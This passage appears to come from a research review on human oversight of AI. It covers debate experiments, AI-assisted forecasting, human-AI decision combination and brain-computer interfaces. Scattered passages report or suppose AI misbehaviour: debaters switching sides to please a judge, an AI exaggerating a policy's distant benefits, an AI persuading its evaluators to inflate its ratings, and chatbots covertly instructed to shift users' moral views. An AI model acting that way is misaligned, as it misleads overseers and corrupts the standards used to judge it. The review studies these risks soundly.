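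This suggests measuring how well human overseers judge the particular kind of question at issue, where an answer key exists, rather than comparing people with an AI in general.

### Debates on moral questions

Among these experiments, only *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested value judgments. The researchers started with 300 subjective questions. Most were moral dilemmas, and some were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four language models answered each question five times, and then again after it was reworded. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which all four models stayed consistent after the rewording. This gave them a stable position to treat as each model's belief, but it removed over half the questions, probably including many of the hardest.

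The models then debated each other in pairs, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge instead of a person. Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend and described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would hear that the judge was vindictive. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favor, but did so much less often when the judge wasn't described. In RLHF, a similar tendency would lead an AI to defend whatever its evaluators already think.

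All four models won more often when they defended their own position. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared many of the debaters' views, because language models learn from similar data, and favored those positions from the start. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told the debaters' views, it rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

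The judge's behavior fits the second explanation. In debates where both sides spoke at once, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its judgments on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. This looks like success if the goal is stability, but it could also mean that the judge's answers were settled beforehand and the debates hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favored whoever spoke second, and speaking order isn't a good reason for a moral verdict.

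Without a correct answer, success can only mean that verdicts are stable or that judges still endorse them after more thought. A verdict shouldn't depend on who speaks last, but it should be able to change when someone raises a consideration the judge had overlooked. To test for endorsement in the dam example, researchers could show some people a debate about whether protecting 8,000 residents justifies moving 60 households, ask everyone for a quick verdict, and ask them again after weeks of reading and discussion. Debate would have helped if the people who saw it gave quick verdicts closer to their later conclusions than the others did. The researchers would also need to compare the two groups' later conclusions, to check that the debate hadn't just fixed an opinion in people's minds.

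None of these experiments tested judgments about long-term consequences either. The COVID-19 claims, scientific claims and mathematics problems had answers that someone could look up, and the detective stories had known culprits. Debate might help people notice a neglected risk, or it might make an unlikely disaster vivid enough to seem probable. Researchers could test this over shorter periods by holding debates on events due within a few months, asking judges for probabilities, and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

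## Whether AI assistance improves forecasts and deliberation

An evaluator who has to predict a policy's effects can ask an AI for help. How much this helps varies with how people use the AI and how well they forecast without it.

### An assistant designed to be wrong

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the level of a stock index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant while they worked. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. To average errors across questions, the researchers divided each error by the control group's standard deviation on that question.

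| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, careful | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one than in the control group, and the difference between the two assistants wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers asked both assistants for forecasts directly, the biased one was further off on every question. It predicted nearly six times the true number of arrivals by sea, while the careful one was 20% too high. If people improved because they received accurate forecasts, the biased assistant should have helped much less.

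Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty may help people even when the numbers are poor. Another possible explanation is that, on one question, some participants seem to have confused Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, with its price and guessed far too low. The biased assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

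However, the researchers dropped the question only after seeing the results, and that question doesn't explain all of them. The biased assistant's users also had smaller errors on the stock index and the number of commercial flights, although the assistant's own forecasts for both were worse. Also, no group worked without an AI, so the weak model might have made the control group less accurate, though the researchers think this is unlikely. An evaluator whose forecasts improve after consulting an AI therefore can't conclude that the AI's advice was sound.

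### Copying, confirming and reasoning

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) analyzed forecasts by 77 people on live questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. The outcomes became known between November 2025 and January 2026. Teams of three worked on ten questions each, with or without one of four AI models, and each member made their own forecast. Afterward, Ming grouped the people who had used an AI by how they had worked with it. Lower Brier scores are better, and Ming multiplied them by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

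| Who made the forecast | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who copied the AI | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| The market | – | 3.5 |

People who used the AI to confirm a guess would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Those who reasoned with it scored 3.8, where lower is better, and beat all four models, the best of which scored 4.6. The market did slightly better than this group, at 3.5, although Ming writes that the group matched or exceeded it.

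These differences depend on the sorting. The 42 people with an AI averaged about 13.5 overall, only a point better than people without one. Ming doesn't report whether whoever sorted them already knew their scores. Knowing the scores could have made successful forecasters' reasoning look more thoughtful. The effective sample may also be smaller than 42. Each group's size is a multiple of three, and the 42 people made up 14 teams of three, so Ming may have sorted whole teams. If so, the best and worst results each come from three teams, whose members shared the same ten questions. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

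Another result, if it holds up, matters for attempts to improve evaluators. General cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people working alone (its correlation with error was about −0.45), but hardly at all among people using an AI (−0.10). Perspective-taking, the habit of considering other people's points of view, predicted accuracy somewhat better in the AI group (−0.32).

Preventing people from copying didn't make most of them reason better. Ming gave another 30 people an AI that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned with it, compared with 21% in the main study. But the would-be copiers scored 14.9, about the same as people working without AI. Users also disliked it, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

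### When the pair does worse than its better member

A much larger body of research compares people, AI and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which, apart from a correction for small samples, is

g = (average performance of the pair − average performance of the comparison) / standard deviation

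Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI help outperformed about 74% of people without it. But the pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

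Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI pairs again beat people alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 results allowed that comparison. The researchers manually checked just 30 papers at each stage, so errors in the data are possible. But the two reviews cover almost entirely different studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

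This is discouraging for human oversight of AI systems that outperform people. Most of the experiments in the 2024 review gave the person the final decision, as oversight usually does.

### Keeping human and AI judgments independent

People can rely on an AI too much, by following wrong advice, or too little, by ignoring correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured both across ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. In these tasks, people mostly kept their first judgment. They adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them.

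An alternative is to combine the judgments without letting either influence the other. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

This procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The researchers calculated these results from judgments people had already made, rather than running the procedure live. It would have required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

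If everyone's mistakes are independent, and people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, then

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person sides with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it. With h = 0.70 and a = 0.75, accuracy is 80.5%, better than either a person or the AI alone. With a = 0.95, it is 88.9%, worse than the AI alone.

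The procedure overrules the AI only when two people independently disagree with it. It therefore improves on the AI only as long as two people who agree are more reliable than the AI is. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that two agreeing people are right is

h² / [h² + (1 − h)²]

For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is 84.5%, so adding them to an AI more accurate than that lowers accuracy. The limit is lower if people tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and mistakes they share with the AI also reduce the benefit.

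Giving people advice worked better than the independent procedure when the AI was wrong. The independent procedure was 11.9 points less accurate in those cases, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It still came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. If both gaps stayed the same, advice would be more accurate overall once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. Advice could also be better for a more accurate AI whose rare mistakes are very harmful.

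AI advice was usually still less accurate than the procedure when it came with an explanation. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with 16 versions of such advice, and the procedure was clearly more accurate than 11 of them. The three versions that beat it all involved detecting fake hotel reviews, which people did correctly only 51% of the time. A tiebreaker who is close to guessing adds little, and the same could be true of people judging the distant effects of a policy.

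Prediction markets are another way to combine judgments. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) had people trade alongside trained programs on whether published findings would replicate. The mixed markets were at least as accurate as markets with only programs, except in marketing and education. But each field had only five test studies, so the exceptions could easily be due to chance.

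Independence is harder to preserve if everyone consults the same AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult one authoritative source. Their errors could then coincide even if they never speak to each other. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect in each group's median forecast, but the results again depended on the Bitcoin question.

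### How AI forecasters compare with professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. It combines each side's predictions into a team forecast and scores the teams on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the gap between the teams' scores for each season so far.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
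|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), but the teams could still differ in skill. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 4.9 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.4 points for the bots. Nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every individual bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Adding weaker bots to the AI team made it worse, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

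The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from another set of questions. Several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on this benchmark, but the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

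Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact to news whenever the market does, and that tournament questions are too short-term to support broad conclusions. The Metaculus results make it hard to argue that professionals are still far ahead on short-term questions, but they don't show whether the same is true of longer-term ones.

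### Months and decades

Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter, all had answers by the end of May. Schoenegger's participants looked five weeks ahead, and Ming's a few months at most. Scoring the forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders meant waiting up to 25 years. Current language models are too new for even a ten-year forecast of theirs to be scored.

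Testing the models on the past doesn't solve this, because a model asked to forecast from the standpoint of 1997 was probably trained on text about what happened next. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage and recommend live or simulated questions to avoid it. But forecasts on live questions about 2050 can't be checked until then.

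AI can already help with parts of a long-term forecast. It could immediately tell the evaluator who treated a 0.4% annual risk as the total that the risk over 25 years is 9.5%. But someone still has to supply the annual risk, and short tournaments provide little evidence of whether an AI can distinguish 0.4% from 0.1%. Among 300 questions about independent risks of this size, we would expect 1.2 disasters at the higher rate and 0.3 at the lower. The results of a single tournament would therefore rarely distinguish a forecaster who had the right rate from one who was off by a factor of four.

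*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether AI can predict the difference a policy makes. AI forecasts of effects measured in economics studies were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect or the average effect found in other papers. They also tended to be more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. Beating these simple benchmarks doesn't show that AI is better than experts, and economics studies like these rarely follow people for decades. But forecasts of this kind are more useful for comparing two liver rules than predictions about Tesla's deliveries.

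### What an overseer adds when AI forecasts as well

If an AI forecasts as well as professionals do, most evaluators who adjust its short-term predictions will probably make them worse. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting to chess, where a person could still improve on a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, but computers were much stronger than people after that. They expect human help with forecasting to become unnecessary in the same way if AI overtakes people at the relevant skills.

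The chess analogy leaves out the reason for oversight. An overseer knows that a chess program is trying to win, but may not know whether an AI is trying to forecast accurately. An AI that recommends a policy could predict next quarter's events perfectly and still exaggerate the policy's benefits in 2060 without anyone catching the error in time. A good short-term record is much stronger evidence of ability than of honesty about questions that nobody can check. Human forecasters or a separately developed AI are therefore a useful independent check, even if they are slightly less accurate on average.

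People also decide what to forecast, such as whether a liver score should cover outcomes after the fifth year, and how much weight to give the forecast.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs came closer to matching or beating their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts (p = 0.031). This is a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. For policy advice, an obvious division would be for AI systems to make predictions and check one another while people weigh the outcomes, though people might then want help with the weighing too.

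### Discussing moral questions with an AI

Recent experiments on AI and moral judgment have mostly tested whether an AI can change people's views, rather than whether it can help them work out what they think. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that steered the conversation to nonmoral topics. They rated the acts again immediately afterward, and 47 did so once more about two weeks later.

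| What the chatbot did | Rating before | Rating just after | Rating two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Avoided moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The changes lasted, but the two later ratings didn't differ significantly, so the study's claim that the changes grew stronger is doubtful. Participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the chatbot.

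The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed toward the middle. Extreme ratings tend to move that way when people rate again, even if nobody argues, which could also explain the shift. The control average wouldn't reveal this tendency, because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the experiment still doesn't show that a chatbot could push the same judgment in either direction.

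*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a design better suited to that question. In the first study, 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas alone. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two AI models that had different moral programming. In a final session, participants judged the dilemmas again without the AI. Because the assignment was random, a lasting gap between the groups would mean that people's moral views depended partly on which AI they talked to. The conversations were short, with about 2.5 exchanges per dilemma.

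Some people who change their moral judgment after an AI argues against it might have changed it anyway. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a dilemma after the AI argued against it. But in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of sacrificial dilemmas, 8% to 20% of people switched sides between sessions without any such argument. The studies differ too much to subtract one rate from the other, so it is unclear how many reversals the AI caused.

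People's own explanations can help distinguish persuasion from reflection. After a moral decision task in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), one participant explained that the AI "led me to think as if it were murder", which is at least a reason the person could examine later. Others valued the AI's rationality but thought it lacked the empathy that moral judgment requires. These explanations are imperfect evidence, because people can invent reasons for a change they didn't notice at the time.

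None of these measures shows that people endorse their new views. A rating that stays the same for two weeks could mean that the person changed their mind after careful thought, or that they haven't thought about the question since. To find out, researchers would have to tell participants what the chatbot's instructions were, show them their old and new ratings with the best arguments against each, and ask which they stand by. If people who had talked to AIs arguing opposite sides each stood by the view they had been led to, even endorsement would depend on which AI they had talked to.

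Such influence also matters for training because if an AI persuades evaluators to share its priorities, its ratings will rise even if its behavior hasn't changed, and RLHF will reinforce those priorities. Developers could at least detect this by having evaluators record their judgments before and after consulting the AI. A consistent shift toward the AI's position would show that it was influencing the standard used to judge it, but not whether the original standard was better.

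## What brain-computer interfaces and brain stimulation have done for cognition

An evaluator who could reason better without advice might be harder for an AI to persuade. Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are the best-known candidate for improving thinking directly, but so far they have mainly helped people with paralysis to speak, type and move a cursor. In research closer to thinking itself, electrical stimulation improves some patients' memory for lists of words. Computers also estimate from brain activity how likely each member of a group is to be right, and weight the members' votes accordingly.

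### From brain activity to words on a screen

Most BCIs work in three steps, and some add a fourth:

1. Electrodes record electrical activity in the brain.
2. A decoder, which is a statistical model trained on earlier recordings, estimates what the person is trying to do.
3. A computer turns the estimate into text, speech or the movement of a cursor.
4. In some devices, electrodes also stimulate the brain, often in response to what they have just recorded.

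*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that uses the first three steps. Surgeons placed four 64-electrode arrays in the speech motor cortex of a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had paralyzed him and made his speech very hard to understand. When he tries to talk, the decoder estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthesizer can read them out in an imitation of his former voice.

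The fourth step is more common in treatments for movement disorders. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, describes stimulators for Parkinson's disease that track a rhythm in a deep brain region and adjust their voltage to match.

Implanted electrodes can record the firing of individual neurons, but they require surgery, and in Card's study the wires pass through the skin. External devices don't require surgery. The most common is a cap of scalp electrodes that records an electroencephalogram (EEG), in which each electrode measures the combined activity of a very large number of neurons. External recordings therefore carry much less information, but they can still be used to decode language. According to the same essay, Tang and colleagues used external brain scans to reconstruct stories that people were hearing or imagining, and people could block the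 decoding by thinking about something else.

### What implants do for patients

The strongest recent results come from very small numbers of people.

| Task | Participant | Speed | Accuracy | Typical speed without paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech in daily life | Man with ALS | 56 words a minute | 92% of sentences at least mostly right | 160 words a minute |
| Typing | Man with a spinal cord injury | 22 words a minute | 98.4% of words right | 36 words a minute on a smartphone |
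| Cursor, university trial | Same man with ALS | 2.90 bits a second | Included in the speed | 8 to 10 bits a second |
| Cursor, Neuralink | One participant | Over 10 bits a second | Included in the speed | 8 to 10 bits a second |

The man in Card's study used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and kept a full-time job. Setting it up took his caregivers about 20 minutes a day. He produced 183,060 sentences and rated them himself: 53% were right immediately, 13% were right after he corrected them, and 26% were mostly right. A sentence with errors can still be fluent, such as "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated as mostly right.

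Card and colleagues also report word accuracy above 99%, but they measured it while the participant tried to say aloud sentences shown on a screen, at about 31 words a minute rather than 56. When he mouthed the sentences silently, which he found less tiring and came to prefer in daily life, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. If errors are independent, a ten-word sentence would be fully correct 90% of the time at 99% accuracy and 70% of the time at 96.5%.

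Speech decoding has improved more in accuracy than in speed. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of implant trials, lists earlier systems that reached 62 and 78 words a minute. The slower one got 23.8% of words wrong.

In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) assigned the keys of an ordinary keyboard to 30 attempted finger movements, with each of the ten fingers pointing up, pressing down or curling. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences. One participant, a man with a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters a minute. The second, who had ALS and could not speak, was slower, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

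Some of this accuracy comes from a language model, software that predicts which words are likely to follow each other. In *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026) examined seven of the faster typist's sessions and found that the decoder misread about 10% of characters. At that rate, about 40% of five-letter words would contain an error, so the language model presumably accounts for much of the reduction to the final error rate of 1.6%.

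Cursor speeds in bits per second combine how quickly and how accurately someone selects targets. Picking the right square out of 64 conveys six bits, so 2.90 bits a second is about one correct pick every two seconds, and 10 bits a second is one every 0.6 seconds. Neuralink (2024) reported that its first participant had improved from 4.6 to 8.0 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that by January 2026 another participant had passed 10 within a week of starting. These are the company's own figures, and the university trial placed its electrodes to decode speech rather than hand movements, so the results don't show which device is better.

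Newer devices produce sound directly or have no external wires. In September 2026, Paradromics, a neurotechnology company, announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone. In November, researchers at the University of California, Davis reported translating a man's brain signals straight into intelligible speech. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS also sang a musical scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026).

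### Why restored communication isn't better judgment

Researchers in these trials scored whether the output matched what the person was trying to say or select. If the man with ALS had dictated a mistaken forecast, a perfect device would have reproduced the mistake. Nobody measured whether his judgment improved, and there was no particular reason to expect it to. The device enabled him to do his job, but he presumably reasoned about his work with the same abilities he had before he lost his speech.

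The position of the electrodes supports this view. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that the leading speech devices record from the motor and premotor cortex, where the brain prepares commands for the muscles. The essay compares using them to repairing a broken wire between intention and action. The person has already done most of the thinking by the time the decoder can detect a word.

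Faster output would also do little for an evaluator who can already use a mouse. Reporting which of two AI answers is better takes one bit, which even the slower cursor in the table could send in about a third of a second. Even when people compared very short robot clips for Christiano and colleagues, they must have spent most of their time watching and deciding. Someone evaluating a liver allocation rule would spend almost none of their time communicating the verdict.

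The faster typist's average speed with the BCI rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute over seven sessions, while the decoder's error rate showed no consistent trend. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that the man had learned a skill, and found that his brain activity while typing became more compact as he sped up. They didn't test whether the practice helped with anything other than typing.

### Stimulating memory

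Memory experiments come closer to enhancement because researchers try to change how well the brain does a mental task. The participants are usually people with epilepsy whose doctors have implanted electrodes to plan their treatment. Researchers ask them to study lists of words, stimulate their brains during some of the lists, and compare how many words they recall with and without stimulation.

Early results were mixed. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation*, a methods paper, lists earlier studies in a table, including six in which stimulation made memory worse and five in which it helped, although one of the five found only a trend. All six harmful results came from stimulating the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories, or the surrounding medial temporal lobe. Three of the five favorable results came from stimulating the fornix,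 a bundle of nerve fibers connected to the hippocampus.

Timing matters as well as location. In open-loop stimulation, the device follows a fixed schedule whatever the brain is doing. Closed-loop stimulation responds to the brain's current state:

1. A patient studies some lists without stimulation, and a classifier learns which patterns of brain activity tend to precede forgetting.
2. While the patient studies new lists, the classifier looks for those patterns.
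3. When it detects a likely lapse, the device stimulates the brain.
4. Researchers compare recall for these lists with recall for lists without stimulation.

The reason for doing this came from the Restoring Active Memory project, which aimed to help veterans with brain injuries. The project found that stimulation improved recall when the brain was encoding a word poorly but worsened it when encoding was going well, according to *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a 2017 meeting.

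An invented example shows why this favors closed-loop stimulation. Suppose a patient spends half the time in a poor state for learning and half in a good one, and would later recall 20% of the words studied in the poor state and 50% of those studied in the good one, for an average of 35%. Stimulation raises the first figure to 30% and lowers the second to 40%. Stimulating in both states therefore leaves the average at 35%, while stimulating only in the poor state raises it to 40%.

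| When the device stimulates | Recall, poor state | Recall, good state | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| During every word | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Only in the poor state | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| In the state the classifier calls poor, if it is right 70% of the time | 27% | 47% | 37% |

Stimulating throughout changes recall in both states, but the changes cancel out. The gain is five points with a perfect classifier and only two with a mediocre one.

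Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, applied closed-loop stimulation to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. According to *Neuroprosthetics*, a review of the field, this improved recall more consistently than open-loop stimulation had. In *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation on Memory*, which also tested stimulation at random moments, closed-loop stimulation of the left lateral temporal cortex produced significantly better recall than no stimulation.

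The benefit depends on exactly where the electrode is. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that closed-loop stimulation of this region improved memory specifically at sites near white matter, the bundles of fibers that connect different parts of the brain. The largest gains came from sites that were also strongly connected to the brain's memory network. The older fornix results fit this pattern, because the fornix is also white matter. But doctors place the electrodes for medical reasons, so the patients with well-placed electrodes may have differed from the others in ways that also affected memory.

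Researchers have also tried stimulation during sleep. In *Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans*, 18 patients with epilepsy spent one night with stimulation and one undisturbed, in an order that varied between patients. A device used recordings from the medial temporal lobe to time pulses elsewhere in the brain, usually near the front. It delivered the pulses in five-minute blocks spread over about 90 minutes. The study reports better memory consolidation, the process that makes new memories last.

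### How far the memory results go

In the word-list results, stimulation seems to repair lapses more than it raises a person's best performance. It helped in the poor state but did harm in the good one, so someone already concentrating well might gain nothing. It could still help an evaluator near the end of a long day, when fatigue adds noise to their ratings.

The design also can't show a lasting benefit. Researchers compare recall on lists with and without stimulation, which measures the effect on the words a person is studying at the time. If the person's memory improved permanently, recall would rise on both kinds of list, and the comparison would not detect it. Recalling more words from a list also doesn't show that someone would remember an argument better or use it well. Researchers would have to test people on other tasks days or weeks later, with the stimulator off, to find out.

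Most evaluators don't have epilepsy and are unlikely to have brain surgery to rate AI outputs. External stimulation, which sends weak electric currents or magnetic pulses through the scalp, is more realistic for them. But if implanted stimulation works only close to particular fibers, external currents may be hard to aim well enough because they spread out as they pass through the skull. Miao (2026), a review of closed-loop stimulation, is optimistic about its medical uses but describes cognitive enhancement in healthy people as exploratory. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, likewise treat enhancement with implants as a future possibility whose consequences people should consider in advance.

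### Weighting votes by decoded confidence

A collaborative BCI combines brain recordings from several people to reach one decision. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a review of the field, describes three ways to do this. The computer can average everyone's raw EEG signals, feed features of all the signals into one classifier, or decode each person's signals separately and combine the results by voting. Voting often works best, especially if the computer uses each decoder's numerical score and not just its final answer.

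In one version, people give their own answers in the ordinary way, and the computer uses their brain activity only to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The group's decision is the sign of

Σ weight × vote

where each vote is +1 or −1. If people make mistakes independently, the best weight for someone who has a probability p of being right is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Someone who is 90% likely to be right gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is 60% likely to be right gets 0.41. The first person would therefore outvote five people of the second kind.

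Good estimates of confidence can make group decisions much more accurate. Suppose five people answer two-choice questions. Half the time, each person sees the answer fairly clearly and is right 90% of the time. Otherwise they guess, so each is right 70% of the time overall. A simple majority would be right 84% of the time. If a decoder could identify who was guessing, their votes could be ignored, which would raise accuracy to 92%. But this works only if people are unsure about different questions. If a hard question makes all five guess, their votes get equal weight and the decoder adds nothing.

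*Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* tested the idea with ten people on a visual matching task. Groups almost always did significantly better when the computer weighted their votes by brain activity, alone or combined with response time, than groups of the same size did by simple majority. However, ten people make only three separate groups of three, so comparing many groups means reusing the same people in different combinations. That makes the results less certain than the number of groups might suggest.

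A majority vote is also an easy baseline to beat. In the same experiment, people who answered faster were more accurate, and a computer can time answers without recording anyone's brain. People can also say how sure they are, as the judges of the science debates did. The EEG cap is justified only if decoded confidence works better than these simpler measures or adds something to them.

Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making*, tested the method on two more realistic, militarily relevant tasks, one involving a patrol. Their system combines brain activity with behavior and other bodily signals. It can give a group answer as soon as the fastest member has voted, and the answer becomes more reliable the longer the group waits. They report significant gains in speed and accuracy.

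The members don't communicate in these systems, which keeps their judgments independent. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* notes that groups who talk freely can do worse than their best member, for example when one person dominates. Keeping judgments independent also helped when people worked with an AI, and this doesn't require brain recording.

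The gain from a collaborative BCI comes from how the computer combines the members' answers, not from any member seeing or thinking better, so it disappears when they take off the caps. By the definitions used for other methods, a collaborative BCI is closer to assistance than to enhancement.

It would also be difficult to use for value judgments. To learn which brain activity accompanies correct answers, a decoder needs examples that someone has already marked right or wrong. That is easy when the question is whether two shapes match, but nobody can mark a preference between two liver rules as right or wrong. A decoder trained on shapes might still detect how sure people feel about the rules, but, as with the debate panels, certainty may not be a sign of better judgment. Speed is also an unreliable sign, since people may answer a moral question quickly because they haven't noticed what makes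 it hard.

### From word lists to judgments about policies

The experiments described here measured communication, recall, motor learning and perception. They didn't test forecasting, moral judgment or choices with delayed consequences, so they don't show whether stimulation or a BCI could improve any of these.

Better memory would probably help an evaluator with tasks such as keeping the details of one long proposal in mind while reading another. It would help less with deciding how many years of life for one patient outweigh a shorter gain for another.

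Memory enhancement could even make value judgments look better than they are. Someone with an enhanced memory might recognize the repeated comparisons in the kidney experiments, despite their reshuffled layout, and repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. Their response stability would rise even though they were no clearer about their priorities. A fair test would use new cases that involve the same trade-offs.

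## Whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee AI

Some technologists and AI safety researchers expect BCIs to do much more than improve recall of word lists. They propose that BCIs could improve oversight by enhancing the people who oversee AI, merging those people with AI systems, or recording their brain activity as data about what they value.

### What the advocates propose

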